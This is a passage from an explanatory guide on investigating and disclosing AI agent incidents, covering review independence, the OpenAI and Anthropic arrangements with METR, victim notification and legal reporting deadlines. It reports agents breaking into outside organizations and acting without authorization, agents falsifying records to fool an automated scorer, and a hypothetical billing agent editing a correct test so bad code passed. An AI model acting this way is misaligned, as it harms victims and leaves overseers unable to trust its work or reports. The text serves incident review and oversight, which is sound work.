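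A filter can remove only the kinds of misconduct that someone has thought to look for. To remove the rest, the operator needs to know which run each piece of training data came from. If the billing company had trained a small support model on 50,000 of its agent's answers without recording which runs they came from, it would have to throw away all of them or trust all of them, because it couldn't pick out the answers from the bad runs.

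## Who should run the review, and who must be told?

The engineers who set up the billing agent can search its runs fastest because they have access to the records and know where the tests are and why the rounding policy changed. But they accepted the agent's code, so a long list of bad runs would reflect badly on them.

Insiders can work fast. Anthropic found three break-ins within two days of starting its July 2026 search. Outsiders first have to learn how everything works. Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit to OpenAI, when they learned it was an agent's name.

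An operator has reasons to find little, because bad findings can drive away customers, delay a product or lead to lawsuits. These incentives can lead even honest reviewers to define the population too narrowly, stop searching a round too soon, or choose the more flattering of two explanations that both fit. Anthropic's July explanation, which it withdrew in September, was the more flattering one. Anthropic's own staff corrected the explanation, so an internal review can recover from such a mistake, but the public had the wrong account for at least a month.

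Outsiders can also improve an internal review by asking for complete records. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts after METR's investigators found that the first set lacked most of the relevant activity.

A sensible arrangement is for the operator's staff to preserve the records and run the searches, while someone who doesn't report to the agent's managers approves the review population, draws the random sample and decides when to stop. At the billing company, that could be an internal auditor or an outside accountant working with an engineer from another team. Suppliers should help but not make these decisions, because the model's provider would probably prefer the fault to lie in the scaffold, and whoever built the scaffold would prefer it to lie in the model. Anthropic did its July review with Irregular,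 which had built the misconfigured exercises and was therefore both a useful source and an interested party.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, on July 29, 2026. It set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. OpenAI said it chose the first date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the package server, and the last because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators could answer seven questions:

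1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or meant to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym, the test they were taking, contribute to their behavior?

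OpenAI asked for the last question. The question was fair, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, but the answer also shifts some of the blame to the test.

The agreement excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, which is what a look-back review is meant to find out. It also excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The outside investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before both reports were published on August 26, and checking its claims was out of scope, so their report doesn't confirm OpenAI's.

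The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more transcripts. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators could say whether the redactions mattered. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

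METR's agreement with Anthropic, which Anthropic announced on September 9, appears to be considerably broader:

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Period | June 26 to July 13 | Includes transcripts from outside the incident window |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | No published list |
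| Staff | Nine researchers answered questions | Employees may share confidential information |
| Running the models | Not possible for the main model | Under discussion in July; not mentioned in September |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Not stated in the September announcement |
| Payment | None | METR's policy is to take none for risk assessments |
| Results | Published August 26 | None found by early December |

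If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on November 4. METR's *Updates* page shows no report on these incidents through November 5, but that page doesn't list all of METR's reports. A delay wouldn't necessarily mean trouble, because Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. Until METR publishes something, outsiders can't tell how well these terms worked.

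### The dispute over independence

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the first investigation for it to be called independent. The company chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions, could remove material before publication, and had locked away the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. The investigators would also need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited to study the next incident.

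The investigators reply that OpenAI was forthcoming and widened their access when they asked. They also didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. No law required OpenAI to let them in, so it could have invited nobody if they had insisted on much tougher terms.

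METR had faced the same problem earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relationships with companies influenced which redactions METR contested. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The critics are right about the scope, because even honest answers to the seven questions can't show whether OpenAI's agents attacked anyone else. But the report does include damaging findings on the points it covered. It says that agents joined the attack knowing it was unethical, and that some falsified their records. It is good evidence about what happened from July 7 to July 13 but weak evidence about the rest of the year.

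Anthropic has since offered a METR team more access, similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

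Redactions can leave readers with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example from a different subject. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

An investigator can also depend on the company it investigates, whether or not the company pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids direct payment, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering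 as well as evaluations.

### How air-accident investigators get access

After an air accident, investigators have a legal right of access, so they don't have to negotiate for it. In the United States, the aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately and preserve the wreckage. The board decides what to investigate, can inspect records and issue subpoenas, and publishes its own findings.

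An independent investigation can still involve the companies. The airline and the manufacturer usually supply experts, since they know the aircraft best, and they can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis. US law bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. Under international rules, a preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

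No comparable body investigates AI agents, so politicians have asked some of the questions that OpenAI's agreement left out. In a September letter, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization, and to say whether it had restricted information for METR and Redwood. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions of his own, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Such letters can pressure a company, but the senators still depend on its staff to search the records.

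An airliner crash is obvious, but an agent can break into a company without anyone outside the operator finding out, and sometimes without the operator noticing either. Legal powers to investigate would therefore do little good without a duty to look for incidents and report them.

### Telling the people affected

The operator should first tell anyone whose systems or data the agent reached, because they may have no other way of finding out. By July 30, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

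Anthropic sent the notices three days after it identified the incidents. That is fairly quick for a company, but stolen passwords keep working until their owners replace them. The operator can send a useful notice long before it knows why the agent acted as it did. The recipient mainly needs to know when the agent got in, which accounts and systems it used, what it read or changed, which credentials to replace and whom to call. The notice should also include indicators that the recipient can search for in its own logs.

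Notifying the victim can start a deadline for it too. Under EU data protection law, an organization generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An organization told only that "some data may have been accessed" would spend much of that time trying to find out what happened.

Customers who relied on the agent's work are harder to identify, and the operator needs its records of where each output went to find them. A useful test is whether customers would act differently if they knew. A customer the billing company undercharged by a cent may need only a correction on the next invoice. A business that copied the rounding function into its own software should hear about the problem at once, even if the billing company is still checking how serious it is. The company should also tell the model's provider, which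 may have thousands of other customers using the same weights.

### Legal deadlines for large developers

Regulators come with fixed deadlines, but the events that trigger them are narrower than a reader might expect. The main rules for a large AI developer are:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
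| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A "critical safety incident", with a definition close to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | A "serious incident" that the system caused or probably caused | Generally 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for the most disruptive incidents |

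California's definition covers four kinds of event. Two involve death or injury, one after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

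Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary EU code of practice that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed allows 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other serious harm. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2, 2027, when the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

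The July break-ins show how much these definitions leave out. Nobody died, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal their actions, so its incidents probably didn't meet California's definition. There is a stronger argument that OpenAI's did, because its agents falsified records to deceive an automated scorer during a hacking test that wasn't designed to provoke deception. The EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit both companies' incidents best, though lawyers could dispute whether it covers unreleased research models.

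The billing company's edited test would trigger none of these rules. The company may still have duties under its contracts or consumer law, and it shouldn't assume it can stay silent just because no AI reporting deadline applies.

### Publishing before the review is finished

A 72-hour deadline will often pass before a review has properly begun. METR's investigators first arrived at OpenAI on July 29 but didn't get the larger set of transcripts until their third visit, which began on August 15. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's behavior could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts.

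Waiting for the full results before telling anyone would leave victims exposed and other companies unaware that they should check their own tests. Anthropic, for example, searched its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. But speed also causes mistakes, and Anthropic says its search was incomplete and its early analysis limited partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

Its July notice did say that it reflected the company's current understanding and might change. The weakness was that it stated claims of very different reliability in much the same way:

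| Claim on July 30 | Basis at the time | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into three organizations in six runs | Transcripts of the runs | Still stands |
| The models believed the real systems were simulated | What the models wrote | Anthropic withdrew it |
| The earliest incidents dated to April | The runs searched so far | Anthropic found one from January |

A better first notice would sort its statements by how well the operator can support them. The billing company's might include:

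- What it has established: the agent changed a correct test, and the faulty code then produced 4,000 wrong invoices.
- What it is assuming: no other part of the billing system is affected, because the remaining tests pass, but engineers haven't yet checked it with new tests.
- What it is still searching: reviewers have searched the 12,000 main transcripts for edited tests but not the subagent logs, so the number of bad runs may rise.

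The notice should include the date of the next update and what could change by then. It should refer to the known cases as "the cases found so far" and avoid words like "isolated" until a search can support them. It doesn't need to explain the agent's motives.

The public version should leave out some details, such as victims' names and unfixed flaws. Anthropic published its notice before it had reached the third organization, but it didn't name any of the three. Regulators can receive more than the public does. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and lets developers amend them, so a developer can report what it knows within 15 days and correct the report when the search turns up something new.
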